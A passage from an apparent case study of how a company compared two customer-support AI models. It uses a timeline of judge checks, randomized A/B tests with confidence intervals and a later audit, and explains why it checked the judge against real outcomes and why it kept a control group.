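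| 5–8 January | Judge 1,000 of A's logged replies with known outcomes; replay 1,000 tickets through B; have staff read 100 of B's replies | Verdicts don't predict outcomes; B leads by 12 points on the judge's score and writes four times as many long replies | Stop buying verdicts and spend on outcomes |
| 11–15 January | Let B answer 50 tickets while staff read every conversation the same day | No dangerous errors | Start the A/B test |
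| 18–24 January | Assign 2,000 customers at random, half to each model | Outcomes complete on 31 January | Stop early only for safety |
| 1 February | Compare resolution rates | B − A = −6 points (−10.2 to −1.8); long replies do worse than short ones | Keep A |
| 2–5 February | Tell B to write only short replies, and replay 1,000 tickets | The judge passes 60%, against 64% for A; the predicted resolution rate is 70% | Test the revised B despite its lower score |
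| 8 February–7 March | Assign all 20,000 customers at random, half to each model | Outcomes complete on 14 March | – |
| 15 March | Compare resolution rates | Revised B − A = +2.0 points (+0.7 to +3.3) | Release the revised B to 90% of customers and keep a random 10% on A |
| 17 May | First audit: compare the two groups on tickets from 15 March to 9 May | +2.0 points (+0.5 to +3.5) | Keep the revised B, and keep the 10% on A until renewals can be compared in September |

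Checking whether the judge predicts outcomes is the most valuable early step and one of the cheapest. A's log already contains the outcomes, so the company only has to pay for 1,000 verdicts. If it had trusted the judge's score without this check, it would have released the original B and rejected the revised one.

The company needs a second experiment because it noticed the effect of length in the first one, and a pattern found by searching the data may be partly luck. The second experiment is ten times as large because detecting the expected gain of only two points requires about 8,700 customers per arm.

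The main drawback is that some customers get the worse model. The pilot and the first test leave about 63 more tickets unresolved than A would have, and keeping 4,000 customers on A until the audit means about 80 fewer tickets are resolved. But the company would learn within nine weeks if the supplier had changed the model, or the customers had changed, in a way that removed its advantage. If the audit interval had been entirely below zero, the company would have moved everyone back to A. If it had included zero, the company would have kept both groups running and analysed the results again on a date fixed in advance, with a threshold adjusted for the second analysis.
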